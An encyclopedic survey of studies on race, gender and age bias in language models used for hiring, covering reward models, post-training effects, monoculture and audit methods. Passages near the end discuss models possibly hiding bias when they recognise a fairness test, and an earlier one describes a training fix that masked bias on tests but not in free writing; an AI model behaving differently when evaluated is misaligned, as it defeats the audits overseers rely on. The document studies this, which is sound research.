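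The training method that Demir and colleagues used compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If the reward model adds the same bonus to every answer when the prompt mentions one group, the bonus cancels out and does no harm. A preference for different kinds of answer for different groups does not cancel out. For example, if the reward model scores warm answers higher when the prompt mentions a woman and plain lists higher when it mentions a man, the language model learns to offer women reassurance where it would give men information.

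Demir and colleagues tested the effect on a Qwen3 base model with four billion parameters. They first trained it on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, which left it unhelpful but nearly even-handed. They then trained it for 1,000 steps to maximise Skywork's score. Its answers became more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions about people depended more on race and gender. Three other language models, used as judges, also detected more differences in its advice, tone and assumptions.

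Training can hide a bias. One attempted remedy penalised a model for changing its next-token probabilities when only the group in the prompt changed. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of fairness. In free writing, however, it still inserted remarks about race or gender, and its answers to the two versions of a prompt became less alike as they went on.

### Swapping the example answers

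In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or finetuning affects a model's biases more by swapping the example answers used to finetune two base models. They studied cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people, rather than discrimination. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Stereotyping was one of the 32 biases they measured.

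*Instructed to Bias* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a colleague, reported that base models showed little cognitive bias and their post-trained versions showed much more. Post-training therefore seemed to be the cause.

For the swap, the researchers trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on two sets of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, and repeated each combination three times with different random numbers. Models built on the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, which suggests that the examples were not the main source of bias. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a group's members are close together and far from other groups. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104, grouping them by examples scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that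 other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a latent bias, which later training brings out or adjusts. This would explain both papers' findings. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal, and the base model was far from determining everything. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and the main experiment used a low-compute form of fine-tuning with no preference training, so a commercial developer's post-training may well change more.

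### Ten models before and after post-training

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied hiring directly. They tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, each from a different developer and released in 2025 or later.

Each prompt described a vacancy and two invented applicants from the same occupation, and asked which one to interview. The researchers drew the job titles, degrees and skills from data on real vacancies and online career profiles in 76 occupations, most of them graduate jobs. They then made eight versions of one profile, varying the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year to suggest an age below 35 or above 45. Each version ran 20 times, half of them with the rewritten profile listed first, because the order of the applicants can affect a model's choice. With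 ten vacancies per occupation, each base model and each post-trained model made 121,600 decisions.

The callback rate is the share of runs in which the rewritten profile won. The table shows how many percentage points each trait added to this rate before and after post-training, adjusted for how well both applicants matched the vacancy.

| Model | Black (vs white) | Female (vs male) | Older (vs younger) |
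|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | +3 → 0 | +3 → 0 | 0 → −2 |
| Falcon H1 | 0 → 0 | +6 → +5 | −4 → −2 |
| Gemma 3 | −7 → 0 | +1 → +4 | −1 → −2 |
| GLM 4 | +4 → +3 | 0 → 0 | −6 → −13 |
| Granite 4 | −6 → +1 | 0 → +4 | 0 → −10 |
| Ministral 3 | +1 → +1 | +2 → +2 | −2 → −6 |
| Moonlight | 0 → +5 | +1 → +1 | 0 → −5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | +1 → 0 | +3 → +10 | 0 → −5 |
| Olmo 3 | +2 → 0 | +3 → +2 | −5 → −9 |
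| Qwen 3.5 | −1 → +1 | 0 → +2 | −3 → −1 |

Age shows the most consistent change. The base models together called back older applicants 2.1 points less often than younger ones, and post-training widened that gap by another 3.6 points. It shifted eight of the ten models against older applicants, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 moved the other way.

The average shifts towards Black applicants (1.5 points) and women (1.1 points) were smaller and much less consistent across models. The racial shift is close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4. The gender shift falls to 0.5 points without Nemotron Nano 3, though it remains statistically significant.

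Post-training also made the models better at the task. The match between applicant and vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates in base models and 16.5% in post-trained models. Race, gender and age together explained 1.5% in base models and 1.6% in post-trained models. An employer would therefore have good reason to prefer the post-trained version, which also has the larger age penalty.

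Olmo 3's developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. The penalty for older applicants was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after training on example answers and 9.3 at the end of post-training. Training on example answers also brought the largest improvement in the use of qualifications. These results come from a single model, and Bone and colleagues did not search its example answers for the cause.

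### Did post-training reverse the older gaps?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, favoured applicants with white-sounding names, whereas models released since July 2024 show either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black applicants. One hypothesis is that base models learn old prejudices from the web and that developers now train these out, sometimes overcorrecting.

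If so, base models should disadvantage women and Black applicants, and post-training should remove that disadvantage. For race, Gemma 3 and Granite 4 fit this description, but most of the others don't. Across all ten base models, women were already 2 points ahead of men, and Black applicants were only 0.3 points behind white ones, so post-training had little disadvantage to reverse.

A second comparison gives the hypothesis more support. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had models choose between two CVs for jobs in 177 American occupations. Each CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status outright. In ten pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

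These percentages are large because the starting effects were tiny. The paper's coefficients imply that a woman's chance of beating an otherwise equal man rose from 50.6% to 53.2%, and a Black candidate's chance of beating an otherwise equal white one rose from 50.5% to 52.4%. Those shifts, of 2.5 and 1.9 points, are not far from the 1.1 and 1.5 points in the other experiment. The direction was more consistent, though, as all 20 post-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Their ten pairs came from only three developers, which may explain some of the consistency.

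The base models in this experiment also chose almost at random. Qualifications explained practically none of their decisions, and post-training raised the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. Part of the growth in the demographic effects may therefore reflect choices becoming less random overall. The disability penalty grew by less than the weight of any qualification did. A base model that cannot do the task may show no bias because its choices follow no pattern, so comparing models before and after post-training cannot fully separate a new bias from an existing one that the base model's choices did not reveal.

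Wang and colleagues suggest that the example answers explain why disability fared differently. In 110,295 safety-related conversations from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, the set used for Olmo 3, arguments for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% rarer than similar arguments about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining the model on a rebalanced set. It is also hard to square with the other experiment, in which Olmo 3's 2-point preference for Black applicants disappeared during post-training. The results may differ because the experiments signalled identity in different ways. Examples about fairness to Black people could affect a model's response to the word "Black" more than its response to a name like Darnell.

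Neither experiment can show what changed between 2023 and 2024, because both use recent models and OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-3.5-turbo for comparison. Base models also don't reflect web text alone, since some pretraining corpora now contain example answers, such as the Flan data in Dolma 1.7. Neither experiment varied religion, so the effect of post-training on decisions about Muslim, Jewish or Hindu applicants remains unknown.

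### One bias, many employers

The ten models in *Monocultural Biases* came from ten developers, yet eight were biased in the same direction on age. One possible reason is shared training data. Most developers use Common Crawl, and many sets of example answers are public, though Bone and colleagues did not trace the age penalty to any of this material.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of identical ones. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends the term to shared datasets and notes that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Applicants risk systemic exclusion, in which all or nearly all the models that employers might use reject the same person.

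Suppose 100 equally qualified older people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 20 of them and advances the rest. In one labour market, the ten models have unrelated biases, so each rejects 20 people as if at random. In a second, all ten models penalise the same thing, such as a degree from before 1990, and reject the same 20 people.

| | Ten unrelated biases | One shared bias |
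|---|---|---|
| Rejected by each employer | 20 | 20 |
| Average interviews per applicant | 8 | 8 |
| Applicants with fewer than five interviews | about 1 | 20 |
| Applicants with no interviews | practically none | 20 |

An audit of any single model would give the same result in both markets. The harm differs because a person needs only one job. An applicant who gets eight interviews instead of ten is only slightly worse off, while one who gets none may stay out of work.

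*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the share of applicants whom every employer rejects when employers decide independently. If each of *n* employers interviews a quarter of applicants, that share is (1 − 0.25)^*n*, which is 24% for five employers and 0.3% for twenty. In the paper's simulations with real models, the share was much higher when every employer used the same model. When employers used different models from the same developer, it was only somewhat higher than when they picked models at random.

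Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave them a callback rate below 50%. About 1% of applicants would have met this rule if each model had decided independently at random with even odds, and about half would have if the models had always agreed. The actual figure was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

Most of the rise came from agreement about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38 for the part unrelated to demographics and by 0.09 for the demographic part. Agreement about qualifications can be reasonable, since ten good recruiters would also agree about a weak applicant. But it cannot explain differences between groups, because the eight versions of each profile had the same qualifications. Exclusion rates in the post-trained models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%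 across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, and averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

Post-training widened the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 5.4 percentage points in the base models, where rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3%, to 9.5 points. The inequality shrank as a ratio, however, because the highest rate went from nearly three times the lowest to less than twice it.

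The 17.3% also doesn't predict how many people would be shut out of work, because all ten models compared the same applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, while real applicants face different rivals for different jobs. The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers had the models rate applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, the rate was below 1% in the base models and between 47% and 55% in the post-trained ones, and older applicants again fared worse.

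*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, employers sharing a model changes who ends up without work, but not how many people do. This answers the complaint that monoculture creates unemployment, but not the complaint about discrimination, since the paper accepts that the change would be especially worrying if it fell on one race or gender.

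The best evidence from real applicants concerns an older kind of software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a supplier that scores applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. An earlier experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, with no single supplier screening them all. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern of independent decisions almost exactly.

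Some of the overlap at pymetrics arose because the company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, much as an applicant sends the same CV to many employers. Applying to more employers did help. When Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

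## Unequal treatment of job applicants by gender and ethnicity

Bommasani and colleagues compared pymetrics with a correspondence audit that sent 83,000 invented applications to human employers. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models, usually by giving a model one CV under several names. In most audits of models from 2025 and 2026, the name made little or no difference on average when the model judged one applicant at a time. Larger gaps, often in favour of women, still appear when a model must choose between two people.

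### The correspondence audit and its human baseline

Researchers who audit employers send realistic CVs to real vacancies and count the replies. They assign the names to the CVs at random, so neither group's CVs are better on average, and a difference in replies too large to be due to chance must come from the names. A name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity, so the researchers can't always tell which one an employer reacted to.

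In the best-known audit of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), CVs with names like Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than equivalent CVs with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Callbacks were rare for both groups, at roughly 9.7% and 6.5%, so the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points. The impact ratio was 0.67.

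The later audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), covered 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at large American companies. It reported that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. This gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, so a company one standard deviation above the average had a gap of about 4 points, and one the same distance below had almost none. Men and women did equally well on average, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points because some companies favoured men and others women.

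A model is easier to audit than an employer. A recruiter would notice two identical CVs, but researchers can send a model exact copies thousands of times because it normally retains nothing between requests.

### Early audits of models

Researchers who audited language models from 2023 and 2024 disagreed about which groups the models favoured. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) summarises the 2024 study with the starkest result. The study covered three text-embedding models, E5-Mistral-7b-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. Such a model turns each document into a list of numbers rather than writing an assessment, and other software ranks the CVs by how closely their numbers match those of the job description.

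Wilson and Caliskan put 80 names on 554 CVs, used language models to compare the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the top 10% of CVs for each job. They then tested, for each model and occupation, whether the groups were equally represented. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names never had an advantage over white men's.

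These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they don't mean that 85% of the selected CVs had white names. The choice of names may also have contributed to the result. Wilson and Caliskan picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text corpus as the Black names, to reflect the American population. A model might favour a common name regardless of the group it is associated with.

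*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The researchers took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, changing the name, pronouns and similar details to suggest a man or woman of one of the four ethnic groups. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, rated each version from 1 to 5. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

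Gaebler and colleagues also point out a limit of every name-swapping test. If software deletes the name before a model processes the CV, the model will pass perfectly, yet it may still give people lower scores for other details that suggest their group. Removing names and pronouns from the Texas applications made little difference to the gaps between groups, and the models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from what remained.

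VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues that found a third pattern. Five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) scored about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men below white men. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more than white men, white women 0.22 more, and Black men 0.30 less.

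If an employer advanced every applicant who scored 80 or more, the difference in scores would cut Black men's chances of advancing by 1.4 percentage points and raise Black women's by 1.7. A test of race alone would barely detect this, because the bonus for Black women offsets the penalty for Black men. With equal numbers of men and women, the average Black applicant would score only 0.07 points below the average white applicant.

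### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan used one method to compare models of different ages. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving the applicant a telephone interview. That made 24,024 pairs per model for race, and adding men's and women's versions gave 48,048 for gender.

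In the table, a positive gap favours white applicants or men, and a negative one favours Black applicants or women. Brackets mark gaps that were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The callback rate and the share of changed decisions both come from the test of race. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in 2025.)

| Model | Released | Callback rate | White minus Black, points | Decisions that changed with the name | Men minus women, points |
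|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | (−0.37) | 8.1% | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
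| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | (−0.40) | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | 7.4% | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | (−0.18) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names and men. It advanced only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. McNemar's statistic for that split is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and none of the 12 tested on gender significantly favoured men. After the correction, seven favoured Black names and nine favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by ethnicity or gender.

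Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the 1.6 points that the human audit of large employers found within the same company and type of job. But the model advanced 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, much closer to equality than the 0.67 in Boston and Chicago. The disparity is larger when measured by rejections, since Black applicants were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women was more consequential because the model advanced only 25% of applicants. Its gap of 5.8 points therefore puts men's impact ratio at about 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule.

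Names may have changed individual decisions even where the gap was near zero. GPT-5.4-mini's flip rate on race was 7.4%, though some of that may be noise. The researchers set each model to always pick its most likely word and treat the resulting decisions as repeatable, but hosted models can vary between runs even on that setting.

The paper's main conclusion is that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. This is well supported for the later generation, since the 13 models tested came from eight developers and none significantly favoured white names. For the earlier generation, the paper relies on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, and other audits of GPT-3.5 disagree. GPT-3.5 rated women and minorities higher on the Texas applications and scored women higher in An and colleagues' experiment. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes another test, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5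 was biased against men in all three industries studied. Claude 2, also from 2023, rated women higher in Texas too. Models from 2023 therefore did not consistently favour white men across different kinds of test.

The prompts were also sparse. They gave the company, job title, location and date of each vacancy but not its requirements, so the models had little to match applicants against. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the test of race but 45% in the test of gender, although both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of CV.

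### Current models in three formats

The early audits used different models, CVs and questions, so comparing them can't show which difference explains their conflicting results. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposed that question format explains much of the disagreement. Lukk gave 14 models appeals for charitable aid under different names. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side.

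In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and two open models, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3. For each field, they took 12 profiles and put 40 names on each, covering men and women of four ethnic groups. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applicants in groups of four, with ties allowed.

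Some groups of four contained a single profile under four names, and every model tied all of these groups. The models also tied every group in which the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which indicates that they were ranking matching applications equally rather than recognising a fairness test and hiding their preferences. The tied groups were no use for measuring bias. The useful rankings came from disguised groups, in which the four profiles differed in quality. The researchers rotated the names so that each ethnic group appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list.

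Before collecting any data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). At the usual threshold, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. None of the comparisons was significant after the correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, within the range of chance.

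The ratings were slightly higher for Black applicants in two of the three fields. On the five-point scale, they scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, and either difference would have been statistically significant if it had been the only one tested. Both are about half the advantage that Lukk found in charitable aid. When the researchers repeated the hiring ratings with two of the models and let them reason before answering, the advantage nearly disappeared.

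A finding of no bias means little if the method couldn't have detected any. To test their method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

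The analysis estimated the two smaller disparities at about the right size, but their ranges include zero, so it couldn't distinguish them from no bias. It reliably detected only disparities of 0.25 or more. The largest ranking penalty in the charitable-aid study was 0.067 places, well below that threshold.

To look for effects that small, the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked places in hiring. This let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places, or one place lost in every 19 rankings. They have no comparable result for lending or triage, where a penalty of 0.067 places could still exist.

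Other biases in hiring remain possible. Names were the only identity cue, so the results don't cover ethnicity conveyed by dialect, a photograph or a direct statement. With only twelve profiles, a bias confined to one profession could escape notice. The researchers also used minimal prompts, while an employer might use a long one that includes its own preferences.

Newer models show equally little bias on average, but their scores vary when a test is repeated. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs from 0 to 100, then added a name or a line stating the applicant's gender, ethnicity or origin. None of these additions significantly changed either model's average scores or rankings. But Luna's score for an unchanged CV typically varied by about 4 points between runs, while the largest difference between groups was a third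 of a point. Just repeating the test removed an average of 29.6% of Luna's usual top-five applicants from the shortlist, and 18.3% of Sol's.

Random variation like this can hide a small bias. For comparison, Ul Haq and colleagues tested JEV, a program that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV's scores hardly vary between runs, so they could detect much smaller effects. It scored women's names 0.16 points above men's, Black names 0.24 above white ones and Asian names 0.11 below. All three differences were statistically significant but too small to matter except to an applicant exactly on the cut-off.

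Another audit, *Minimal But Conditional* (July 2026), first confirmed that its three models gave stronger CVs higher scores, since a model that scored everyone the same would look fair. It then tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, loosening the instructions and adding the language of "culture fit" that real employers use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small, though one model, whose weights are freely downloadable, did react to a few explicit signals of minority status.

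### Audits that still find gaps

The largest gaps come from tests in which a model must choose between two people. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, took 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and asked six small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", described as equally qualified. They then repeated the test with the titles in reverse order. The table shows how often each model chose the woman. The last column is the simple average of the other two, which roughly cancels the effect of order.

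| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Ministral chose almost entirely by position, which made it look like the most sexist of the six models in the original order. On the averages, only Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 favour men and three other models favour women, although the paper's abstract says that most of the models tend to favour men.

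The findings about particular occupations are more convincing, at least for Llama 3.1, whose overall rate barely changed with the order. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Across broad occupational groups, its choices correlated strongly (0.84) with how often Indian employers explicitly asked for women. The pattern remained when the researchers left out advertisements that stated a preference. When an advertisement did state one, the model usually complied with the discriminatory request, recommending a man for 87% of those that asked for men and a woman for 90% of those that asked for women.

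*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model chose between a man and a woman in situations such as promotions, university admissions and mortgage applications. The two people's documents differed, so Rozado ran every comparison twice, swapping the gender labels the second time. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases, and in 54.1% when Rozado deleted the line stating gender but left the names.

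The preference for women disappeared when being chosen was harmful, as in layoffs and evictions, where women made up 48.7% of those selected. Ethnicity had an extremely small effect, which disappeared when the documents no longer stated ethnicity. The models also chose the first person in 57.2% of cases, so order mattered about as much as gender.

Other recent papers report large or variable gaps. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, but recommended lower pay for her. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in the job advertisement led open models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to penalise the same candidates.

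### Why the audits disagree

Rozado's experiment found a 12.8-point difference between women and men, while the gender gaps among the 2025 and 2026 models in Gao and colleagues' audit were much smaller, all but one of them below a point. Forced choice probably explains much of this discrepancy. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 10 and adds 0.1 to every woman's score. If it advances everyone with at least 7, the bonus helps only women who would otherwise have scored between 6.9 and 7, perhaps one applicant in fifty. If it has to choose between a man and a woman with equally good CVs, the bonus decides every case. A preference too weak to find in a yes-or-no test can therefore look overwhelming in a forced choice, so the gaps in the two studies could reflect preferences of similar strength.

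The more relevant format depends on how an employer uses the model. If the software scores each applicant separately, the yes-or-no results are closer to practice. If a manager pastes in two final candidates and asks which to hire, the forced choice is closer, and good finalists are often hard to tell apart on paper. Format doesn't always matter this much. The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no reversal between rating and ranking, but their rankings allowed ties, so they don't show how the same models would choose if forced to pick between equal candidates.

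The order in which candidates are listed can create a false bias or hide a real one. If a test always lists the man first, a preference for the first name looks like a preference for men. Rotating the order corrects the average result, but it doesn't help the applicant who happens to be listed second. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first-listed candidate gained an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of any group. The estimates are too uncertain to say that position mattered more than group, but it mattered about as much.

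Mistakes in an audit's construction can also make bias appear larger than it is. In one side test by Vohra and Ravikiran, reworded instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, a large effect on a five-point scale. They then found that their software had put Black names on weaker applications more often. On matched applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

Model age explains some of the disagreement. The six models in the Indian study were small and from 2024, as was Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit. Larger and newer models mostly show smaller gaps. But age can't explain why models from 2025 clearly preferred women in Rozado's experiment and hardly did so in yes-or-no tests.

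Models may also show less bias when a prompt is recognizable as a test. In the charitable-aid study, Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. The racial difference was $36 when the appeals were identical apart from the names, and $121 when they varied enough to disguise the test.

The hiring evidence that models suppress bias when they recognise a test is weaker. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the five models the earlier requests and asked what the requests had been for, the models described 89% of the transparent comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. If awareness of the test were suppressing a substantial bias, the disguised rankings should have revealed it, but in hiring they didn't. The models also described 89% of the comparisons that varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood as tests of fairness or bias, so they seem to have been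 reacting to the otherwise identical text and not to race or gender in particular.

Results also depend on whether a CV states the applicant's identity or only hints at it, as a name does. Rozado's results weakened when he removed lines such as "Ethnicity: Black". Explicit labels may also explain why *Linguistic Triggers*, which gave them to its models, reports strong effects of culture-fit language, while *Minimal But Conditional* reports almost none. Real CVs more often hint at identity than state it, so tests that use names are closer to ordinary screening.

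### Is a gap in favour of women or minorities unfair?

Legality aside, people disagree about whether a preference for women or Black applicants is a fault. Gao and colleagues argue that it is, because a screener that systematically favours a group "in either direction" fails the basic requirement of equal treatment, which Rozado calls individual fairness. On this view, a man who loses an interview because of his name suffers the same wrong as a woman who loses one because of hers. He did not cause the past exclusion of women, and he may have had few advantages himself. *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about the Texas study, reports researchers' warning against regarding such a gap as a "fairness fix", since it may be an overcorrection from post-training.

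The opposing principle, group fairness, holds that making outcomes more equal between groups may sometimes require treating people differently. Its supporters can point out that hiring by humans is unequal, since large American employers were still less likely to contact people with Black names. They can also question whether identical CVs show identical merit. If a Black applicant had to overcome discrimination to get each job listed, the same CV may be evidence of greater ability or persistence.

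A hypothetical example shows how a model's preference could offset interviewers' bias. A company receives applications from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people who are equally qualified. Its model advances 52% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants. Its interviewers then hire 9.6% of the Black candidates they meet and 10% of the white candidates. The two biases cancel out, and each group gets about 50 jobs. A second company uses the same model, but its interviewers hire 10% of the candidates they meet from each group. It hires 52 Black and 50 white applicants, an imbalance caused by the model.

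The counterweight argument therefore depends on whether the model's preference matches the discrimination it is meant to offset, and the audits suggest that it often would not. Racial gaps vary widely between American companies, but a model would apply much the same preference at all of them. The human audit found that women faced no disadvantage on average in the entry-level jobs it covered, so a general preference for women would narrow the gender gap at some companies and widen it at others. In An and colleagues' experiment, Black women benefited but Black men were disadvantaged, even though employers' discrimination against Black applicants is the usual reason for wanting a counterweight.

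A supporter of group fairness could accept all this and still defend preferential treatment as a policy. An employer that openly adopts such a policy can set the size of the preference, limit it to jobs where a group has been excluded, and explain it to the people it affects. A preference that emerges by accident from a model's training has none of these features, and an employer may unknowingly change its size or direction by rewording the advertisement or switching models.

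## Bias in pay estimates, written descriptions and responses to dialect

A model that gives men and women equal callbacks can still treat them unequally in other ways. Gao and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, accept or reject applicants under different names and found no significant gap by gender or ethnicity. But when Born, Curhan and Bowles asked the same model for salary negotiation advice, it recommended a higher target to men than to equally qualified women (*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, 2026).

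Tests that record only a yes-or-no decision can miss bias. A model can advance both John and Joan, then suggest $2,000 less pay for Joan or write her a duller recommendation. Names are also only one identity cue. A manager's note that calls Joan "caring", or a message in her own dialect, can suggest her group too, and swapping names doesn't test how a model responds to either.

### Explicit and implicit associations

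An explicit association is one a model states when asked directly about a group. Most current chatbots will say no if asked whether women are worse at science than men. An implicit association appears only in how the model does a task that doesn't ask for its view of the group.

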